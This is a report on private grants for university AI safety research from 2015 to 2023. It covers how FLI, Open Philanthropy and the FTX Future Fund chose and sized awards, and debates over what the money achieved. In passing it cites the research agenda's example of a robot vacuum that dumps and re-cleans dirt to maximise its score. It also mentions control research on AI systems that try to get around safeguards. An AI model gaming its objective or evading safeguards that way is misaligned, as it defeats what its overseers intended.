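# Philanthropic grants for academic AI safety research, 2015 to 2023

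## The four grant programs and the field they entered

Between 2015 and 2023, a few private donors paid university researchers to work on AI safety, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing serious harm from them. When the giving began, government science agencies funded hardly any work under that description. Four programs offered money to researchers across many universities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, ran a grants competition in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that draws most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures, started a PhD fellowship in 2018 and a series of research calls in 2021. The FTX Future Fund gave grants for part of 2022. It is still unclear which funded projects became lasting areas of research and how much the donors' priorities changed what academics chose to study.

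### AI safety research at the start of 2015

Very few people worked on AI safety in January 2015, and hardly any of them held university posts in computer science. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 survey of the field, lists five organizations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on mathematical foundations outside academia, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The other three were too new to have budget figures. Open Philanthropy also found that these risks got very little attention from people with real expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

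AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and the Oxford institute. It estimates that spending on technical safety research in universities was zero in 2014 and 2015 and about $1.2 million in 2016. The zero excludes the Oxford institute's budget, which is counted under another heading because the institute, though part of a university, mostly studied long-run strategy. The estimate also covers only people who described their own work as AI safety, so it leaves out computer scientists who, for other reasons, proved programs correct or made models easier to inspect.

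DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already funding some of that neighbouring work, such as mathematically verified software and hardware that resists attack. But Open Philanthropy described the 2015 competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. A professor with a verification project could present it as either safety research or ordinary computer science, and donors later worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe work they would have done anyway in a funder's terms.

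### The Puerto Rico conference and its two documents

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to Puerto Rico. *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), FLI's own account of the year, reports that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand and that essentially everyone present had signed an open letter by the end. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge center that studies risks of human extinction, reported over 70 signatories on 11 January. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of AI; Tom Dietterich, then president of the main US association of AI researchers; and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (FLI,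 2015), now has 11,251 signatures on FLI's website.

The signatories committed themselves to little, agreeing that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that concrete work could begin immediately. Open Philanthropy was unsure how many of them meant to endorse research on the danger of losing control of advanced AI. It reasoned that if they did, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously, and if they did not, experts were neglecting it, which was also a reason for concern. Since it saw reason for concern in either case, its argument depended little on the signatures, which are weak evidence of what computer scientists believed in 2015.

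The substance was in a longer companion document. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out short-term questions in economics (which jobs will machines take over, and when?), in law and ethics (who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone?) and in computer science. They sorted the computer science under four headings:

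- **Verification:** how to prove that a system has certain formal properties. Did I build the system right?
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behavior. Did I build the right system?
- **Security:** how to stop unauthorized people from manipulating it.
- **Control:** how people can keep meaningful control once it is running. If I built it wrong, can I fix it?

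Much of the later field grew up around the gap between the first two. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Such a theorem can be correct while the system still does harm, either because φ is false or because ψ poorly states what people wanted. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this sort of mistake, since nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

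The document also had a long-term part, on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One research problem it described was how to verify a program that rewrites itself, possibly many times, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious approach. Russell and colleagues justified spending on such distant questions by comparing it to buying home insurance, which makes sense even if a fire is unlikely, as long as the chance is too high to ignore.

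This agenda was so broad that academics from many fields could apply without first accepting any particular theory of AI risk, which was probably necessary when there were so few specialists. But almost any work on dependable software or AI policy fits somewhere in it, so a funded project's fit with the agenda is little evidence that the money changed what anyone worked on.

### The programs

**The 2015 competition.** Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research after the conference, and within weeks FLI issued a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which a funder names topics and invites researchers to apply. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years starting that September, with roughly half expected to go to computer science. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In July FLI picked 37 teams from nearly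 300 applicants, who had requested about $100 million in total. The winners included non-academic groups, such as MIRI, and academics outside computer science. The largest recommended award, $1.5 million or about a fifth of the round, was for a policy center under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

From 2018 to 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded PhD fellowships to a yearly class of five to eleven doctoral students in machine learning, supporting them for up to five years. FLI later started its own PhD fellowship, and *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) introduced the fellowship's first class of eight students.

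**The requests for proposals from 2021.** Open Philanthropy's 2021 call named four research directions, whereas its fellowship let students choose their own topics. All four directions concerned alignment, the part of AI safety that aims to make a system pursue its designers' intended goals. Applicants had to work with deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI. In 2015, FLI had accepted any project that would make AI more robust or beneficial, even if its call didn't mention the topic.

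Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the **FTX Future Fund** in February 2022. It funded AI safety and other causes, such as pandemic preparedness, until FTX collapsed that November.

| Program | Years | Form of support | Awards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI competition | 2015 call, grants of up to three years | Project grants and one center grant | 37 | About $7 million planned, $6.5 million in FLI's later figure |
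| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Classes of 2018 to 2022 | Support for PhD students over five years | 41 fellows | About $8.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy requests for proposals | From 2021 | Project grants on named topics | Separate grants, no single round | Depends on which grants one counts |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Open call and regranting | Separate grants across several causes | Depends on which grants count as AI safety |

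Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

### Why the totals differ between sources

Sources give three figures for the 2015 competition. The Future of Life Institute's July 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives the size of the whole program. That total combined Musk's $10 million with Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000, and FLI was holding back $4 million of it for later work. FLI planned to award the 37 teams "about $7 million", which matches the $6 million in the call for proposals plus Open Philanthropy's contribution. A later FLI summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million for 37 researchers.

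FLI does not explain the missing half million. My best reading of the evidence would be renewals.

The July amounts were recommendations. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) warned applicants in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) that a committee would review multi-year grants every year and could end, cut or raise them. A few reductions would explain the difference, though nobody at FLI has confirmed this.

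The fellowship figures changed because Open Philanthropy was estimating five years of tuition and exchange rates in advance. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1,135,000 for the first seven students, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1,245,000 for the same seven. The 2021 figure fell instead. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists $1,300,000 for five students, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists $1,000,000 for four, though it still names five. Perhaps one student gave up the award. The table counts all five students, and its $8.7 million total is the sum of Open Philanthropy's own figures for the five classes. Using the two Good Ventures figures would raise the total to $8.9 million, which is too small a difference to matter for the scale of the program.

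### Paying for a project, a person or an intermediary

A project grant pays for work the applicant has described in advance. The principal investigator, usually a professor, leads and is responsible for the project, and often spends most of the money on salaries for students and junior researchers. The university takes a share for its general costs, called overhead, which FLI capped at 15%. Project grants give a funder the most direct say over topics, because it can reject a proposal on the wrong subject and refuse to renew a project that strays from its topic, but they also give applicants the most reason to relabel their work to fit the funder's interests.

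Open Philanthropy's fellowships funded individual students and gave them a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research would do the most good, without holding them to a research plan. Open Philanthropy influenced the research mostly through selection, by looking for students who already wanted to make the long-term effects of AI central to their work. This makes fellowships hard to evaluate. If a fellow goes on to do safety research, the money may have drawn them to it, or the judges may have picked someone who was already heading there.

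Donors can also let someone else choose the grantees. Musk's money went first to FLI, which had experts rank the proposals. FLI then advised a charitable fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and that fund paid the universities. Open Philanthropy called this regranting. At the FTX Future Fund, regranting had a narrower meaning, which was giving outside individuals a budget from which they recommended grants on the fund's behalf. Intermediaries may know researchers the donor has never heard of, but they also make it harder to work out whose priorities a grant reflects and easier to count the same dollar twice. AI Impacts ran into the double-counting problem with the Oxford policy center, which Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded through FLI but whose spending appeared under the Future of Humanity Institute.

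The effect of a grant, whatever its form, depends on what would have happened without it. If a professor would have written the same papers on a government grant, the private grant added little to research, even if every paper acknowledges the donor. It might still have helped build the field. Open Philanthropy valued its 2015 contribution partly as field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number and standing of researchers in an area as well as produce results. A paper that would have appeared anyway can help with that if it makes the subject look respectable to the author's colleagues.

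### What counts as an established line of research

Counting papers is a poor way to judge these programs, since most research grants lead to papers of some kind. A stricter test has three parts, and a project has to pass all of them to count as an established line of research:

1. The work outlived its grant. For the longest 2015 awards, which ran to the end of August 2018, this means that researchers were still developing the idea after that date.
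2. Groups that the grant did not pay took the work up.
3. The work appears in later benchmarks (shared tests on which researchers compare systems), in later funding calls, or in the research agendas of AI laboratories.

Some passes are stronger evidence than others that the field has adopted an idea. These donors overlapped, so a group that received nothing from a 2015 grant may well have received money from Open Philanthropy a few years later. If Open Philanthropy supports a topic and then names it in its own call, that shows the funder's continued interest more than adoption by the field. A benchmark from an unconnected group is better evidence. Support for the 2022 fellows was planned over five years, so it is too early to ask whether their work has outlasted the funding.

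The test cannot show that a grant caused a topic to spread. The topic may have spread because AI systems improved enough to make it practical, or because companies needed it for their products. The judges may also have been good at spotting ideas that were already on the rise, so a funder could pass the test every time without influencing the field. The test can miss real effects too, such as when a student learns the field on an unsuccessful project and later does important work on something else. Evidence of causation has to come from comparisons, such as looking at what rejected applicants went on to study or what the winners were publishing before they received the money.

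## Four views of what the grants achieved

Accounts of what the grants achieved differ. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, believes its grants got a field started. It has also acknowledged that other funders might have paid for some of the same work, and it has often put more weight on the people it recruited than on their results. The donors' critics agree that the money had a large effect, but they think it drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing.

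Several of these claims can be true at once. Most of the praise comes from the organization that made the grants, while some of the sharpest criticism comes from researchers whose topics the donors did not fund.

### The grants started research that would have come later or not at all

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the funder had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" beginning in 2015, seven years before the launch of ChatGPT. He credited its grantees with defining work on alignment, governance and control (keeping safeguards effective even if an AI system tries to get around them). He argued that the effects of early grants build on themselves over time. Few philanthropists were thinking about AI risk in 2015, so a small grant could support a large part of the existing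 work, and anything that came out of it had a decade to grow.

On this argument, a handful of lasting ideas could justify FLI's round of 37 projects, even if most of them didn't succeed. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to know which research directions would matter, and it hoped FLI's competition would widen the range of approaches. It tentatively favored a few directions, such as making AI systems more transparent and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar settings. It also liked the projects led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano on value learning, in which a system tries to learn what people value.

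Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites Cybench and Redwood Research as successes. Percy Liang at Stanford created Cybench with the funder's support, and evaluators now use it to check advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. Redwood, a nonprofit, pioneered work on control, which researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute now also do. Both Cybench and control research have clearly spread beyond the people who started them. But the funder picked these examples with hindsight from a decade of grants, and Redwood isn't a university group, so its success is little evidence about grants to academics.

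The main rival explanation for the field's growth is that AI got better. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that progress in AI brought many more qualified researchers to safety work and gave them better tools, and that it was slow to act on this and still catching up in 2025. If researchers came because the models had become impressive, the grants may have arrived early without causing much of the growth. A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that safety advocates even made the idea of dangerous superintelligence mainstream, since *2001* and *The Terminator* had spread it decades before. That seems to me a better point about public opinion than about research, because the films didn't teach research skills such as how to test a neural network. A defender of the grants could answer that the field needed trained people in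 place by the time the models became worth studying, and that the money saved some years in getting them there.

### The grants paid for work already under way

Open Philanthropy held a mild version of this view about its own 2015 contribution. One of its reservations was that some of the winning projects were fairly likely to have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would have.

The stronger claim, that most of the money went to relabelled work, rests on the incentives academics face. A computer science professor usually has several projects going and has to keep finding money for students. When a broad call for proposals comes out, the easiest response is to write a new introduction for an existing project. Small awards make this more tempting. FLI told finalists in 2015 that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. That sum would hardly pay for a move into an unfamiliar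 field, but it could extend work the group already knew how to do.

Open Philanthropy was confident that the competition would not have funded the extra projects without its contribution, because Musk's share had a fixed limit. But another funder might have paid for them, or the researchers might have found time for the work without new money.

Relabelling can also be partial. A group that studies robot planning might keep its methods but add one experiment on robots that pursue a badly specified goal. Most of its papers would have appeared without the grant, but the added experiment may be the part that other researchers use. A reviewer who asks only whether the whole project was new will miss the added experiment's value.

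Open Philanthropy did not consider the problem major. It wanted the whole competition to go well, and it worried that talented applicants would lose interest in AI safety if good proposals went unfunded. So it was willing to claim less credit for the research output and to justify the grants by their effect on people.

### The value lay in people and standing

Berger's 2026 letter also supports this view. He wrote that the early money went mainly to training programs and new research centers, because the field was tiny and short of both skilled people and a clear strategy. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), illustrate the uncertainty with questions their colleague Luke Muehlhauser raised in 2020, such as whether tighter regulation would make a catastrophe less likely or push AI development toward countries with lower safety standards. A funder that can't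 answer such questions has good reason to pay people who might answer them later, and to let them choose their own approach.

Berger's main example is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. It began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Since it admits only 4 to 7% of applicants, many of those people may have been determined to enter the field anyway. Because MATS is a training program, its record is better evidence for spending on people in general than for research grants to professors.

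The field's standing is harder to measure than people's careers. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report that ran in the Anchorage Daily News, covers donors and student groups. According to the report, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky saw little status or money to be gained from focusing on AI risks in 2016. By 2023, a postdoctoral fellow was due to teach an alignment course in Stanford's computer science department. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped lead the initiative there, said that it would be "a regular Stanford class" and that faculty interest was growing. The donors can take only part of the credit for this change, because by then ChatGPT had been out for months and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had left Google to warn about AI.

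This view is hard to prove wrong. Open Philanthropy was candid that it did not expect to be able to judge the success of the 2015 grants with confidence, because it expected their full benefits to come through the long-term development of the field. But a funder can excuse any failed project by pointing to a benefit with no date or measure. A fairer test would be whether the funded students stayed in AI safety more often than similar students without grants.

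### A few donors steered attention toward one picture of the risk

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team and later founded the research institute DAIR, thinks the money put pressure on the whole field. At a 2023 event, which Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled that ten years earlier researchers could avoid people who feared superintelligent AI. They did not have to accept those people's ideas on the grounds that "that's where the money comes from". She said that avoiding such people had become impossible in the past few years.

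Gebru was talking mainly about effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. In her view, these ideas appeal to billionaires because they ask the rich to save humanity from a future catastrophe without asking them to give up their wealth or treat their workers better now. She contrasted that catastrophe with harms people were already suffering, including the distress of Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output and false accusations caused by face recognition. In a paper that DAIR summarizes, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the movement to build human-level AI uses the language of safety while producing systems that harm marginalized groups. But much of her evidence about donors at the Truthdig event concerned companies such as Anthropic, so it is weaker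 evidence about what happened in universities.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, describes how donors could influence the field without giving anyone orders. It presents AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community forms its ideas in the four places the paper studies: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a campus club, read its recommended books, take a job at an AI company and keep reading papers on the community's forums. At each step, the people who provide social support also help decide which questions seem important. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that FTX Future Fund grants strengthened this community and its influence on outsiders. In a later episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe,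 *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she described a community that sustains itself by constantly renewing its own sense of urgency.

They chose not to examine AI ethics researchers in depth, so their study can describe how one community grew but can't measure whether the other lost people or money as a result. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a broader claim by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish. The same gap affects this claim. Such a limit would be more serious than a shift in topics and harder to detect, because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write.

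The Washington Post's reporting gives the clearest picture of the money on campus. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars to build a pipeline of talent, and its fellowship for student organizers paid as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses. Edwards liked how readable the forum writing was, but worried about "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's alignment group, planned to concentrate on students and avoid targeted outreach to AI professors who did not share its outlook. This supports the charge that donors influenced students, but fits poorly with the claim that they redirected professors, since at least this group was trying to bypass them.

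The funders have answered part of the criticism. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told the Post that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that it and the larger risks both came from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. He added that others gave the larger risks too little attention, partly because the risks seemed speculative, and compared them to pandemics before the coronavirus. His point about neglect is reasonable, but the claim about a common cause is less convincing, because a lender's software may do exactly what the lender wanted and still discriminate.

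Berger and Oehlsen respond to the charge that Open Philanthropy funded a single picture of the risk. They say it gave its early grantees a lot of freedom, knowingly funded people who disagreed about the risks and how to reduce them, and gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. Open Philanthropy also says that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree. But Berger and Oehlsen write that their focus on the highest-stakes risks has not changed since the early days. Their reply leaves the complaint about present harms mostly unanswered, because grantees can disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe while hardly any of them study problems such as mortgage decisions.

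Some share part of the criticism without blaming donors. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously in its *Position Paper* but objects to focusing only on human-level AI when existing models already need governing. Drexler, who writes from inside the field, thinks AI safety researchers took a dangerously narrow view by assuming that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal with its own drive to survive. If he is right, shared assumptions could have narrowed the field regardless of who funded it.

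Funders can steer research more easily when funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* attributes $400 million of 2025 donations to Coefficient Giving, about 70% of the total it lists. Those figures cover all AI safety work and postdate the four academic programs, so they indicate how much power one funder has now but not how it affected universities earlier.

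### Which facts would separate the views

All four views make predictions that someone could check, at least roughly.

| Question | If the grants started new areas | If they paid for existing work | If their value lay in people and standing | If donors steered attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the projects last? | A few did, and groups without grants took them up | Many did, but the work began before the grants | Few did, though the students stayed in the field | Those that lasted mostly concern catastrophic risks |
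| Would the work have happened anyway? | No, or only years later | Yes, under another name | Much of it, but fewer people would have entered the field | Less of it, with more work on present harms instead |
| Did people change topic, or did funders choose people who already had? | Winners took up new subjects after the award | Funders chose people with suitable projects, who mainly changed their wording | Students changed subject more than senior professors did | Researchers moved toward the donors' concerns, some of them away from present harms |
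| Did the calls move the field as a whole? | Topics in the calls grew sooner or faster than similar topics outside them | Safety vocabulary spread, but the mix of research stayed much the same | Recruits, courses and workshops grew first, and results came later | Work on catastrophic risk gained ground at the expense of work on present harms |

It is easiest to check whether the projects lasted, but that doesn't show whether a grant started a new line of research or relabelled an old one. A professor's long-running program will probably outlast a three-year grant in either case. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, reviewed the 2015 projects after only a year and a half, before the longest grants had ended.

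The funder clearly believes that money can persuade established academics to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) reports that the funder has seen many researchers switch into safety, and it invites applications from people who have barely thought about the listed subjects. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an initial $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A list of people who switched doesn't show why they did, but economists have found ways to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic.

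Critics who say that AI safety displaced research on present harms need evidence about both subjects. If both grew, the critics could still argue that research on present harms would have grown faster without the donors, but they would need some comparison to support that. Like Berger, the critics assume that the money moved many people into AI safety. If few professors changed what they studied, that would count against both the donors' boldest claim and the charge that donors redirected established academics.

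## How the 2015 competition chose its projects, and what would have happened without it

In its 2015 call, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to reserve its money for research that nobody else would pay for. Projects had to aim at making AI "more robust and/or beneficial", rather than the usual goal of making it more capable. FLI also told applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA or a company's research budget. If FLI had applied this rule strictly, few winners could have done the same work without a grant.

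The rule was hard to apply, though. FLI expected some overlap with conventional funding. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI went far beyond its 2015 abilities, but a project on a near-term problem also qualified if the solution was likely to be a first step toward solving a long-term problem.

Francesca Rossi, a grant winner and president of a major international AI conference, said in the Future of Life Institute's press release that the program filled a gap in international funding. She was well placed to know, but a grant winner quoted by the funder was unlikely to say otherwise.

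### From 300 summaries to 37 awards

The first proposals were due on 1 March, and an ordinary project needed only a summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget description of up to 200 words and a CV. Applicants asked for an average of roughly $330,000. As Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015), expert reviewers invited about the strongest quarter of the applicants, some 75 teams, to send full proposals by 17 May. These ran to 15 pages and included a detailed budget, the names of three referees and a list of the team's current and pending grants. After outside experts reviewed the full proposals, a panel met in late June to rank them and settle the budgets.

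Most applicants therefore lost on the strength of about a page of text, while a finalist had roughly an even chance of an award.

The Future of Life Institute did not require earlier publications on the topic, because it wanted principal investigators to enter areas that were new to them. But it also asked finalists for a short statement of how the project fitted into their present research program. Comparing those statements with the lists of current grants would reveal a lot about relabelling, because it would show which applicants were changing direction and which were carrying on as before. Outsiders can't make that comparison for the losing teams. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its public explanation of its contribution, that it could not share rejected proposals.

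### How the budget rules favored some topics

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) expected to spend very roughly 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but was willing to adjust this to suit the applications. Its list of awards allows a partial comparison with that plan. Bostrom's policy center received about 21% of the planned $7 million, which used up the whole policy share. The four conference and education grants came to about $449,000, or 6%, less than half of what FLI had planned for education. That left about $5 million for 32 research projects, an average of $158,000 each, on subjects from software verification to legal liability.

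Between the two rounds, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pushed finalists to lower their budgets. The call for proposals had given a range of about $100,000 to $500,000 per project. In an email to finalists, which Open Philanthropy quotes, FLI predicted a much higher success rate at $250,000 than at $500,000, and another significant increase at $100,000. FLI explained that with so many good applications, reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones, and that a small award might lead to follow-up grants. The recommended award for one Stanford project, described in FLI's *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, was $100,813.

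FLI argued in the same email that its 15% cap on overhead made up for some of this, because a grant would pay for as much research as a significantly larger federal one. If a university normally adds 50% to a project's direct cost, a $250,000 award leaves about $167,000 for research, but if it adds only 15%, the award leaves about $217,000. The university has to agree to forgo the difference, though, and some applicants did not know when or whether to negotiate with theirs.

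Another restriction on Musk's donation was that FLI had to spread his $6 million evenly over three years. Projects could last one, two or three years and generally asked for the same sum in each. If all projects started together, a one-year project costing $100,000 would leave $200,000 unspent, because any project that could use the matching money in the second and third years would also need first-year money that had already gone. A two-year project at $100,000 a year would leave $100,000 unspent. FLI could spend everything only by funding three-year projects, regardless of how long the research needed.

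Open Philanthropy's money did not have this problem, so it could pay for shorter projects. Howie Lempel, then its program officer for global catastrophic risks, also helped applicants stretch their budgets over three years. This probably saved some value in about ten projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), its review of the competition a year and a half after the projects began.

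Small, steady grants suit a philosopher or a theorist better than a group that trains large neural networks, which needs computers and engineers. FLI allowed only modest spending on equipment. Open Philanthropy thought that the pressure on budgets, together with the length of the proposals, had made applying less worthwhile. It suspected that this had led some leading institutions to withdraw strong proposals, and that it partly explained why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. This was an informed guess, since the funder had talked to several applicants who were considering withdrawing but stayed in, and had no chance to ask those who left for their reasons. FLI's eligibility rule may have had a similar effect, because FLI did not want projects that companies would fund, and companies were already keen to pay for deep learning.

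FLI also chose to make the 2015 round broad, but it later narrowed its focus. The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced a second round that concentrated on strategy and on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna contrasted this with the "diverse set of topics" in the first round. A researcher who had used a 2015 grant to study liability for self-driving cars, for example, could not count on another grant from FLI.

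### What Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 added

Open Philanthropy decided how much to give only after attending the panel's meeting in June 2015, though around May it had told FLI to expect at least $1 million. FLI had polled its reviewers to estimate how many good proposals there were, and Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. It still concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded, and it chose a sum large enough to cover all the proposals that the panel considered strongest.

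Open Philanthropy had already influenced the selection through Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, who joined the review panel. Amodei argued for advancing 11 first-round proposals, and 10 reached the second round. Four of the 10 won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected at the same stage or had already withdrawn. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the 10 would have reached the second round without Amodei's support, and it largely credited its own involvement for the four awards.

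It also took the four awards as a sign that Amodei's presence had been beneficial, but they are modest evidence of that. Four out of 10 is slightly below the success rate of about one half among all finalists, although that is no surprise for proposals that other reviewers had been ready to drop. The awards also show only that the panel liked the proposals, not how the research turned out.

The clearest estimate of what Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 added comes from the projects near the funding line. About eight of the 37 projects were below that line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. That is about $148,000 per added project, close to the average for a research project in the round. Based on the first-year reports, Open Philanthropy judged that six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, which works out to about $198,000 per project that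 went fairly well.

These figures assume that all eight projects depended on the extra money. In 2015 the funder thought it very unlikely that FLI would have supported them without its contribution. By 2017 it found it plausible that FLI would have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. If so, fewer than eight projects depended on the $1,186,000, and part of it went to larger budgets for projects that FLI would have funded regardless. Because the budgets were so small, preventing further cuts may have been worth nearly as much as funding the extra projects.

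### How the reviewers sorted the projects

The 2017 review also covered the round as a whole. Open Philanthropy grouped most of the projects and, for some groups, estimated whether the work would have gone ahead without FLI.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgment | Would the work have happened anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow | No estimate |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
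| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it would probably not have funded itself | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| 8 | Projects by people or organizations in the effective altruism community | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| 2 | Grants for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and its summer program | No estimate, though it later funded both itself |
| 8 | No description | No estimate |

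The described groups total 29 projects if none overlap. The eight projects without a description may not be the same eight that were below the funding line.

The reviewers clearly judged that nine of the 37 projects probably needed the competition to go ahead. They thought at least some of the work on another 14 would have happened without it, and they gave no estimate for the remaining 14. These were mostly the opinions of Daniel Dewey, the program officer, who had relatively low confidence in them because Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth. A closer look could easily have moved several projects from one group to another.

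### Cheap projects and the worry about relabelling

Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year. This somewhat surprised Open Philanthropy, which expected a single graduate student to cost more than that, and it planned to find out why the projects cost so little.

Its own 2015 account contains much of the likely answer. FLI had told finalists to do whatever they could to lower their budgets, and Open Philanthropy had encouraged applicants to spread shorter projects over three years. A $100,000 award over three years provides about $33,000 a year. A professor can use that for part of a student's salary or a few months of a junior researcher's time, but another funder has to pay for the rest, and that funder then has a say in what the student works on.

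FLI also paid its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants because of how it held the money. Some grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan their work and hiring, and to get their universities to approve the plans. A professor moving into a new subject usually needs a student who will work on it for several years, so the size of the awards and the yearly payments both made such a move harder.

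In 2017, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become "somewhat more concerned" about relabelling. It contrasted relabelled proposals with attempts to find or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. This is the best documentary evidence that relabelling was a problem in 2015, because Open Philanthropy had paid for some of the projects. But it described relabelling only as a possibility and gave no count or examples. The eight projects it did not describe were not necessarily the relabelled ones.

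### Possible effects on government calls

Grants can also influence research indirectly if government agencies adopt the donor's topics. Open Philanthropy reported that Stuart Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call. It understood that NSF program director Hector Munoz-Avila had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, but it was unsure whether the grants competition was also a reason.

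NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), which announced support for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves, came out on 28 August 2015. FLI's grants were due to start on 1 September, so no result from the funded projects can have influenced it. If FLI affected NSF, it did so through the open letter, the text of its call or Russell's reputation.

The connection to DARPA is more speculative. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) is an August 2016 briefing for possible applicants to a new DARPA program for AI systems that can explain themselves to their users. Open Philanthropy believed the program might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but had no specific information that one had caused the other. The timing allows for a connection, since DARPA drew up the program during 2015. But Gunning planned to test the systems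 on data analysis and on autonomous machines, and a military agency has its own reasons to want explanations from both.

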